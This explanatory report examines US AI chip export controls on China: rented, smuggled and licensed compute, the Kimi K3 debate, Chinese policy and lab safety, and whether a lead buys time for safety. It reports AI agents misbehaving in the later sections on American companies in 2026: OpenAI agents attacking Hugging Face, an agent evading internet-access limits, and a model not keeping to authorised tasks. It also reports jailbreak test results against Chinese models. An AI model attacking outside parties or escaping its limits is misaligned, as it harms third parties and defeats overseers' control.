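Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain, because cloud companies do not publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk started with known data centres, including a large one in Malaysia that involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and added an allowance for those it had not found. The Institute for Progress separately estimates that rented chips provide about a quarter of China's compute.

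These chips seem more useful for large-scale training than ChinaTalk suggests. It doubts that they are much use because they are so far from China. But a company can train a model entirely inside one foreign data centre, so the distance to its engineers matters little, and ChinaTechNews reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their systems in South-East Asia.

Renting gives the leader some control that smuggling does not, because a cloud company can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. McGuire mentioned this as a possible advantage of letting Chinese companies use American clouds. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, objected that an American company can cut off a Chinese customer only if it knows who the customer is. The November 2026 rule controls the export of the chips but not their rental. The House of Representatives passed a bill to control rental, the Remote Access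 Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

### Licensed sales

The H200 sales that Trump allowed could have outweighed the other leaks. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, about as much compute as OpenAI has, according to the Institute for Progress. ChinaTechNews reports that American officials later approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. If all were H200s, they would provide slightly more compute than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 and increase ChinaTalk's total for China by about a third.

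But an approved sale does not mean the chips were delivered. On the podcast, which came out before the November approvals became public, McGuire did not think any H200s had reached China. Because Beijing held back imports and Nvidia later stopped shipping, these sales probably explain little of China's progress so far.

### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, of "industrial scale" distillation of American models. China's government says the accusations are unfounded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described campaigns in which networks of accounts collected their models' answers, and Anthropic named several Chinese companies as responsible. All three American companies are reporting their own findings about competitors. Chan takes the findings seriously but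 thinks distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers have published real advances of their own.

The argument became sharper on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, which makes it one of the largest open-weight models yet, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other software interfaces, in tests by the evaluator Arena, as reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report on the subject "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model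 reduces AI gap with U.S*

K3 did less well in government tests of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never got to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

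Both assessments can be right, because they measure different abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain the pattern. A model trained on another's answers learns only what those answers contain, and American companies try to stop their public models from giving dangerous help with hacking. But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had concentrated on skills that customers pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do much of the programming and office work that had made Anthropic rich.

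A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government rejected the allegations and Moonshot did not respond, according to The Straits Times. K3 is evidence that the controls can be evaded if the allegations are true, and that a Chinese company can get close to the frontier without breaking them if they are false. Critics of the controls can cite either conclusion, but only the first suggests that better enforcement would have made much difference.

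### What the gap would be without the controls

A gap of a few months could mean that the controls have failed, or that China would have caught up without them. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had kept selling China its best chips.

One argument that the controls have failed is that China's lag has not clearly grown. The average lag on Epoch's index rose only from three months to four, and AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. Chinese companies also found ways around the controls. By ChinaTalk's figures, they smuggled about as much compute as they bought legally and rented more than twice as much. McGuire explained that they could train on American clouds and, when Mallaby asked, agreed that by 2026 this loophole was bigger than the part of the policy that worked.

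Lack of money might also have kept Chinese companies behind. Chan attributes their shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to the controls. Companies with a tenth of their American rivals' revenue would probably have bought fewer chips even under free trade, so the controls cannot account for the whole gap in compute.

Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese companies themselves name compute as their main constraint. McGuire expects that without the controls the Chinese government would have subsidised some of the world's largest data centres, just as it has expanded the country's electricity supply. The reported orders for two million H200s are good evidence for the defenders' view. Those chips would have increased China's compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by about 70%, so Chinese buyers evidently had the money for many more chips than they could get.

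The controls have also had less time to work than their start date suggests. After the first rule, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with chip-to-chip connections slow enough to fall outside the rule. Chinese companies legally bought enough of these chips to equal about 155,000 H100s before the United States tightened the rule in October 2023. They could then train models on them for years.

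McGuire argues that the controls become more effective as frontier models need more compute, because a chip shortage that once held China back little will hold it back more each year. The chip figures fit this argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Chinese production. But the gap in released models has not yet widened accordingly. McGuire also helped design the controls, so he has a reason to judge them favorably.

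The controls have almost certainly widened the gap in compute, and have probably kept Chinese models somewhat further behind than they would otherwise have been. Chan similarly judges that the controls slowed China in the near term but did not stop its companies from following closely. The effect on models may be modest, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with far less compute. There is no good estimate of how many months the controls have set Chinese models back.

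### A capable follower

At a panel in October 2026, McGuire said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Measures of released models support him. They put China four to eight months behind, so it is a capable follower, even if its chip production makes it look nearly hopeless.

China's models are also good enough for a government to do harm with, even if they are not the best in the world. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

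In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a trailing state is most dangerous when it is very hostile and close enough for a gamble to succeed. China seems to be close enough. It is less clear whether China sees itself as in that race, since Chan believes Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AGI first.

If McGuire is right that the shortage of compute will hurt China more each year, China may go from a close follower to a distant one by the end of the decade. Defenders of denial hope for this, but Stafford and colleagues suspect that a trailing state cuts the most corners just before it gives up.

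## How China has responded to being denied chips

The chip controls might have led China to put more effort into AI, become more hostile to the United States or take less care over safety. Opponents of denial tend to expect all three. China has clearly put more effort into making chips, and its officials resent the controls, but it is much harder to show that the controls have made Chinese developers less careful about safety.

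### Spending before and after October 2022

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the United States stopped selling it the best chips. Its two largest foundries date from the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), the text of Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress. Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, called for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's core components and key materials within ten years. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

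The national chip fund illustrates how hard it is to separate the effect of the controls from these older ambitions. Its investors, mostly government bodies and state-owned companies, put about 139 billion yuan into a first round in 2014, 204 billion into a second in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) into a third in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have come to about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might account for the other 44 billion, or about an eighth of the round. But two rounds are a weak basis for a trend, and the second may already have been a response to American pressure.

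That pressure began well before October 2022. In 2018 the United States banned sales of American technology to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and over the next two years it cut Huawei off from American suppliers and from TSMC's factories. Within weeks of the ZTE ban, President Xi Jinping told leading scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies such as chips. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, recounts this in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection about that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Chan thinks that the measures of Trump's first term and the rules of 2022 and 2023 all made chipmaking a higher priority for the Chinese government. Treating the years before 2022 as free of denial would therefore underestimate its effect.

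Purchases of chipmaking equipment changed more sharply. Companies in China spent about $30 billion on it in 2021 and $28 billion in 2022, then $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to the trade association SEMI. Some were stockpiling machines they expected the United States to restrict next, and much of the equipment makes older kinds of chips that have little to do with AI. But a global boom does not explain the increase, because spending fell in most of the rest of the world in 2023.

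Spending on AI is much weaker evidence of how China responded to the chip rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, and investment in AI then rose almost everywhere. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese cloud companies to increase their capital spending by about 65% in 2025, according to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (2026). American companies also increased their spending enormously, although they were not being denied chips. Goldman expected China's largest internet companies to spend only 15% to 20% as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as the largest American cloud companies.

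In 2025, private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China, according to Stanford University figures that Zee News cites. This comparison leaves out much of the Chinese state's money, and between 2000 and 2023 government funds put an estimated 15 times as much into Chinese AI companies as private investors did in 2025 alone. But most of that period came before the chip controls, so the total is weak evidence of how the government responded to them.

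### Chinese chips in place of Nvidia's

The clearest effect of denial is that Chinese companies have shifted towards Chinese chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the market, and Huawei sold about half of those, according to Chan. The AI boom increased demand for chips, but it doesn't explain why Chinese companies bought worse ones. Engineers at the Shanghai conference told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American non-profit, that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best and that adapting models to run on them took a lot of work.

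Huawei announced its first Ascend AI processors in 2018, before the 2022 controls, and TSMC made them until the United States stopped it in 2020. That forced Huawei to have its chips made in China, which it might otherwise have put off for years. Chan reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and a group of foundries linked to Huawei want to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. They cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits in a single pass, so they print in several passes with older machines, which spoils more chips and makes each good one more expensive.

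The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying the American chips that Washington allows. In July 2025, after the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws. Officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing later held back the H200 chips that Trump had approved, so part of China's chip shortage now results from its own government's decisions.

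These refusals are among the best evidence about how the government sees the contest. Beijing gave up computing power in the short run to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, which makes sense if it expects to compete for decades. If it expected a single winner within a few years, it would probably have taken every H200 it could get. China's AI companies seem to have been in more of a hurry, since they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. The refusals also suggest that the drive for self-reliance will outlast the US controls. Once Huawei and its suppliers depend on a protected market, the government has a reason to keep Nvidia out even if the United States lifts them.

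Chinese companies have still preferred Nvidia chips for their most demanding work. Paul Triolo, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues' collection, expected Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia chips if it could rent enough of them abroad. He thought it would move to Huawei only if Huawei's new system, which links up to 8,192 chips, proved reliable or if depending on Nvidia became too risky. The November 2026 rule on rented compute has increased that risk. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips have since told some cloud companies to turn away Chinese customers altogether, which goes further than the rule does. If Moonshot and its competitors move their training to Huawei in 2027, that will be stronger evidence than the spending figures that denial speeds up China's chip industry.

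### What Beijing wants from AI

Chinese policy mostly describes goals other than the winner-take-all prize that states compete for in most of the race models. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve many parts of the economy, not to build AGI. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. On AGI, the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

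The government's actions have mostly matched these documents. In February 2026 the commission in charge of China's largest state-owned companies told them to act with more urgency on AI and to turn research into industrial products, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. A secret military programme might not appear in public plans, but one large enough to compete with the American companies would need a large share of China's scarce chips.

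Some official language sounds more like a race. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and head of its main intelligence agency, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and a new area of strategic rivalry between major powers. The quotation is from the translation used in The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*; Cowhig translates "main battleground" as "main arena". But Chen recommended self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach", which is close to the AI Plus plan. His job as security minister also includes describing technology as a source of threats.

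Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI, and they are not always clearly separate from the state. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to build it. Graylin reports that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, which has no conventional business model and expects the government to support it. He found that Chinese developers usually define AGI as AI that is smart enough to do human work, and see it as one long-term goal among several. This modest definition is only weak evidence that China is not in the race, because a system that could do most human work would give a state a huge advantage even if no one called it superintelligence.

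The chip shortage may be one reason for China's interest in practical uses of AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. Chan also cites scarce compute and capital, along with government priorities. Defenders of denial could reasonably claim some credit for this focus. If Chinese companies are avoiding an all-out race for AGI because they lack chips, selling them chips might start one.

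However, the government's preference for practical uses predates the chip shortage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, says the AI Plus plan follows the Communist Party's vision of AI from six years earlier. The plan also resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 plan to spread the internet through the economy. The controls may have restrained China's companies more than they changed the government's goals.

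The argument that a trailing state will gamble on a small chance of victory applies less well to China if Beijing mainly wants useful products, because it can then gain a great deal from AI without finishing first. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by a German institute that studies China, suggests that Chinese models may be good enough for industry and the armed forces even if they are not the best. But the AI Plus plan for wide use of AI covers medical diagnosis, disaster response and law enforcement, where unreliable systems could do serious harm even without a race to superintelligence.

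### How Chinese officials see the controls

Chinese officials have consistently described the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. In September 2026, Chen wrote that certain countries, which he did not name, were using national security as a pretext for limiting others' access to advanced technology, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026). A year earlier, he had called foreign efforts to suppress China's technology industry and block its partnerships the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, as Jiang (2025) reports in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. In April 2026, he listed six kinds of threat to China, including great-power competition over technology, terrorism and separatism, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

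American officials have given Chinese officials reason to conclude that the controls are aimed at China's whole economy. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, which goes far beyond keeping chips out of Chinese weapons.

Enmity here means fear of an American victory, which is different from resentment of the controls. The controls could increase enmity by convincing Chinese leaders that a dominant America would use its power to keep China weak. But they have other reasons to fear American AI. Chen singled out the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as potentially serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and he cited the US-Iran war as proof of AI's military importance. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, took the article as a sign that Beijing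 considers foreign models a real security threat, according to Cumhuriyet's *Çin’in istihbarat şefinden yapay zeka uyarısı*. Those fears would exist without chip controls, and they might even grow if the United States extended its lead by speeding up instead of denying China chips.

Chinese companies and officials still want to do business with the United States. Graylin's contacts at the Shanghai conference told him that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. They most often asked Washington to take Chinese companies off those lists, and some offered to invest in the United States. They also doubted that Washington would keep its side of an agreement. They sound more like aggrieved trading partners than a government that would accept a large risk of catastrophe to avoid an American victory. But people who talk to foreigners at a conference may be friendlier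 to the United States than those who make security policy.

The controls may do more damage by making American calls for caution look dishonest. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution told AFP in September 2026 that Chinese officials had "a deeply ingrained suspicion" that any talks on restraint would be a trap to slow China down, according to TechCentral.ie. The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who called that month for the AI industry to slow down, had long argued for tighter chip controls on China. His proposal involved coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. Chinese officials could easily conclude that he wanted China to slow down first.

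Chen's article appeared the day after Amodei's and did not mention slowing down. Chinese technology executives and leaders had also said little about the idea, according to *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent. Suspicion may explain their silence, or Chinese officials may worry more about AI's threat to Communist Party control than about losing control of the AI itself. Czin's remark is an American specialist's impression, and the two governments still agreed to talks on AI later that month.

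American talk of an AI race may have weakened the position of the people in China who care most about safety. The White House opened its July 2025 AI plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that, at a meeting in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The complaint was about American rhetoric rather than chip controls, and a government could soften its rhetoric without selling China any chips.

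### How carefully Chinese laboratories work

The leading American AI companies publish long reports on their major models, including results from tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or escape human control. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Chinese companies publish much less. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and described detailed safety tests only eight months later, when *Nature* published its paper on the model.

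Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of obeying government rules rather than as a research priority. Few paid much attention to the risk of losing control of AI. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and manage their risks. The companies publish so little that it is hard to judge how far they have kept those commitments.

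Outside tests have found Chinese models easier to misuse. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which means wording prompts to get around a model's refusals. The American models tested complied with 8%. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants customers to choose American models, but Chan writes that other investigators have also found Chinese models weaker in this respect.

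Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models. A user who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Frontier American companies usually keep their weights secret. Anthropic went further with Mythos, whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release, and put out a version with additional safeguards. But open weights also help outside researchers find faults, and after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's defenders used a Chinese open-weight model because an American one had refused to help.

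Since 2023, China has required companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment and register them before launch, while the United States has no comparable federal requirement. The tests mainly concern content that the Chinese government forbids, such as political criticism, so a model could pass them and still be good at helping criminals break into computers.

Triolo saw signs of change at the 2026 conference. Xi spoke about keeping AI under control, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, presented a system for testing models throughout their development. The laboratory develops advanced models, so it has the expertise to examine other developers' models closely. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

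### Whether scarce chips make developers less careful

Several of Graylin's contacts blamed the controls for some of the difference in safety. They argued that laboratories short of compute were more likely to cut corners on testing, so an American government that cared about safety would supply more chips. This is the most direct evidence linking Chinese safety practice to the controls, but it consists of claims by people who want the chips, and they gave no figures for how much testing any laboratory had dropped.

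The claim is plausible for work that needs a lot of compute, such as training a model several times to see which method makes it safest. It is less convincing as an explanation for missing basic tests, because testing a finished model on a few thousand dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it. A company that can train a model the size of Kimi K3 has enough compute to run such tests and can publish the results.

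American companies with plenty of chips also differ widely on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against reckless AI development, graded eight companies. No Chinese company got better than a D, but neither did Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, which own some of the largest collections of AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish and on the institute's priorities, but they suggest that a company's management and culture matter at least as much as its supply of chips. The attack on Hugging Face likewise began at a company with far more compute than any Chinese laboratory.

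Scarce compute could explain open weights better than it explains missing tests. A company without enough chips to serve millions of users can still attract them by letting them run the model on their own machines. Graylin judges that Chinese laboratories publish their weights more for commercial than for political reasons, which is consistent with this explanation. But Meta, which had no shortage of chips, also published the weights of its Llama models. A company that is behind has a reason to give its models away whether or not it is short of compute, because few customers will pay for the second-best model.

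Chinese regulators' focus on political content has little to do with being denied chips. The Communist Party has censored the internet since the 1990s and extended that censorship to AI. Selling China more chips would not make its officials worry less about political criticism or more about losing control of AI.

Researchers could get better evidence by tracking individual companies as their supply of compute changes. If companies that lost their rented chips after November 2026 began to test their models less than companies that kept theirs, the controls would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to know how much compute and staff time each company spends on testing, which few companies in either country disclose.

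### Whether the controls backfired

Critics say the controls gave China a reason to build an industry that the United States will not be able to restrict. Chan, who supports selective controls, thinks they may speed up China's chip development in the longer term. Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", because China's ways of coping with the shortage have become permanent. Triolo adds in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls hurt American and allied chip companies, led China to restrict exports of critical minerals, and blocked progress on international safety rules.

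Some critics argue that American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and that China's advances then persuade Washington to restrict more. Edemilson Paraná makes this case in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. The history of the chip rules fits this fairly well, since the United States repeatedly tightened them after Chinese companies found ways around them. But this cycle does not necessarily make AI development more careless, because China could spend far more on chipmaking without testing its AI any less.

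Defenders of the controls reply that China would have raced anyway, with more chips. China's plans of 2014, 2015 and 2017 support this claim, as do the reported H200 orders. Defenders also regard the delays Chinese engineers complain about as the purpose of the policy. Graylin cites projections from Congress that China will not make a chip as good as the H200 until 2028. The H200 first shipped in 2024, so China would be four years behind.

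Defenders of the controls clearly have the stronger case so far on the amount of compute. The H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered would have provided more than twice as much compute as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Even if Huawei owed its entire output to the controls, which it certainly doesn't, the controls would have deprived China of more compute than they added. Some buyers may have ordered more than they needed because they expected a shortage, but more than half of the orders would have to be excess to change the result.

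The critics could still be right in the long run. If Chinese chips eventually become good and plentiful, the United States will have lost its Chinese customers and its ability to restrict their access to chips. A defender of the controls who expects AI to give one country a decisive advantage before then may accept that loss, because a few years' delay would matter more than who controls the chip market afterwards. Someone who expects the competition to last for decades, as Beijing apparently does, has much more reason to worry about creating a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

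## Whether the leading state uses its lead for safety

Defenders of denial expect a leader to take more care when no rival is close behind. The United States has kept a modest lead over China throughout the chip controls, so its conduct partly tests this claim. If American companies and officials use some of the lead for testing and safety research, denial can reduce the danger even while China keeps trying to catch up. This argument for denial fails if they use the lead only to stay ahead.

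### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument influential in a 2024 series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then advance from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps within months. He thought the risk of losing control of AI would be highest during that period. The leader might have to stop for six months to make sure its systems were safe, or move much of its compute to alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner wrote, "we have no margin at all for safety".

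He saw little hope in a treaty, because a few months' advantage might be decisive and either side could gain it by secretly breaking the agreement. He also warned that American companies guarded their work so badly that China could erase their lead by stealing it, and could then overtake them if it was less cautious.

Anthropic made a similar argument in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. Anthropic called for the US government to close the loopholes in the chip controls and deter distillation. According to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic thought the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if the government acted quickly. That lead would give them time to agree on norms for AI, and more leverage in safety talks with Chinese experts.

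A critic at the newsletter ChinAI has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also disputes Anthropic's assumption that new AI abilities would change the military balance almost at once. If armies and industries take years to absorb a new model, a country loses less by being a few months behind. That weakens the case for denying rivals access, but it also means the leader would give up less by pausing.

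In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four months after Anthropic's paper, the company's chief executive called for more time before AI reached critical levels of capability (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that by 2026 they had become worth studying. He believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he also wanted companies to improve their monitoring and the isolation of systems under test, learn more about what happens inside models, and test them more thoroughly. His condition was that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, and he supported chip controls for that reason, according to The Indian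 Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The United States' lead is too short to allow a year or two of slower progress unless China slows down too. China is four to eight months behind by measures of released models. Amodei wrote in a second essay in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to his proposals.

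Some people who want a slowdown think even two years would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement.

### How much of a lead a company can spend

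A country's lead belongs to several companies that compete with each other. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why this matters.

Suppose an American company has the best model in the world, 2 months ahead of its nearest American competitor and 6 months ahead of the best Chinese company. It stops improving its models to work on safety, while everyone else continues at full speed. After 2 months the American competitor catches up, and if the leading company keeps waiting, the competitor will advance the frontier instead. The pause therefore delays the next generation of AI by only 2 months, even though the country began with a 6-month lead over China.

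If a rule made both American companies stop, they could wait 6 months before China caught up. China could shorten that time by copying their work.

| Case | American lead over China, in months | Months of delay before someone draws level |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company stops alone | 6 | 2 |
| Denial has doubled the lead, and the company stops alone | 12 | 2 |
| A rule makes both American companies stop | 6 | 6 |
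| The same rule, but China has gained 3 months through distillation | 3 | 3 |
| The same rule, but China has stolen the newest model | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, denial doubles the lead over China but gives the leading company no extra time. Denial helps only when something stops the American companies from overtaking each other. A wider lead over China would then give them more time, provided they could protect their models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying models or stealing secrets. Theft would help a country less if it were short of chips.

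The example assumes that China would keep up its pace while America slowed down, which may be wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American companies should be about 13 months ahead of the top Chinese ones, because they have roughly sixteen times as much compute. This is based on how much models have improved with compute in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. ChinaTalk thinks they gain further by buying training data cheaply once it is a few months old, and by hearing which methods worked.

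A follower that depends on copying the leader's models has less to learn from when the leader stops releasing them. If American companies held finished models back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects that the true gap would hardly change. Slowing the research itself would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. Copying therefore shortens the American lead, but it also means that the United States would lose less of that lead by delaying releases or slowing research.

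These figures are rough, and the dependence may not last. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. If such measures succeed, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China.

### What American companies did in 2026

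OpenAI stopped work several times after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In August it suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, after an agent evaded the limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools. It then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

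These decisions are evidence that a leading company will stop during a race. But OpenAI stopped after accidents, for reasons related to controlling its own agents. It had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. A model that ignores its instructions is also hard to sell, so a company that did not care about shared disasters might have made some of the same choices. Nothing OpenAI announced suggests that it stopped because China was far enough behind.

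Anthropic provides better evidence that a leader will choose to give up time. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from building more capable models to safety and security. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on its successors, although safety work can start immediately.

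Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Not all of Anthropic's American competitors waited, and Google had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, so the frontier may have kept moving at much the same speed.

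Anthropic has been more cautious about promising to pause. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy to make pausing conditional on having a significant lead. This follows the argument that a lead makes room for safety, since a company that is well ahead can pause without being overtaken. But an American competitor can remove the lead as easily as a Chinese one. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the condition will seldom be met, however far behind China is.

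Amodei (2026) gives China as his reason for rejecting a complete stop, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he also accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. He would therefore probably support less of a slowdown if China were level with the United States, which is some evidence for those who defend denying rivals access to advanced AI.

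Yet President Trump had cited the same lead as a reason not to slow down at all. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for Amodei's first essay. Chief executives risk little by praising a slowdown that the government has ruled out, but some of their employees seem to have wanted one too. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

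The two rivalries seem to have affected different decisions. Competition among American companies probably limited how long each was willing to stop, since the delays lasted weeks and fear of China alone would have allowed several months, though the work may only have taken weeks. Rivalry with China mattered more in Washington, where the wish to keep the country's lead gave the president a reason to refuse a mandatory slowdown for every company. Without such a rule, American companies could not use most of that lead for safety.

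### How competing companies set the pace

Several economists modelled this problem in 2026. The most detailed estimate is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper that models three American companies and no foreign rival. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three companies' potential gains.

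Arriving first helps a company win a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched competitors wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Going slower gives safety researchers longer to learn before each step, which lowers the danger of every later step, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems that already exist.

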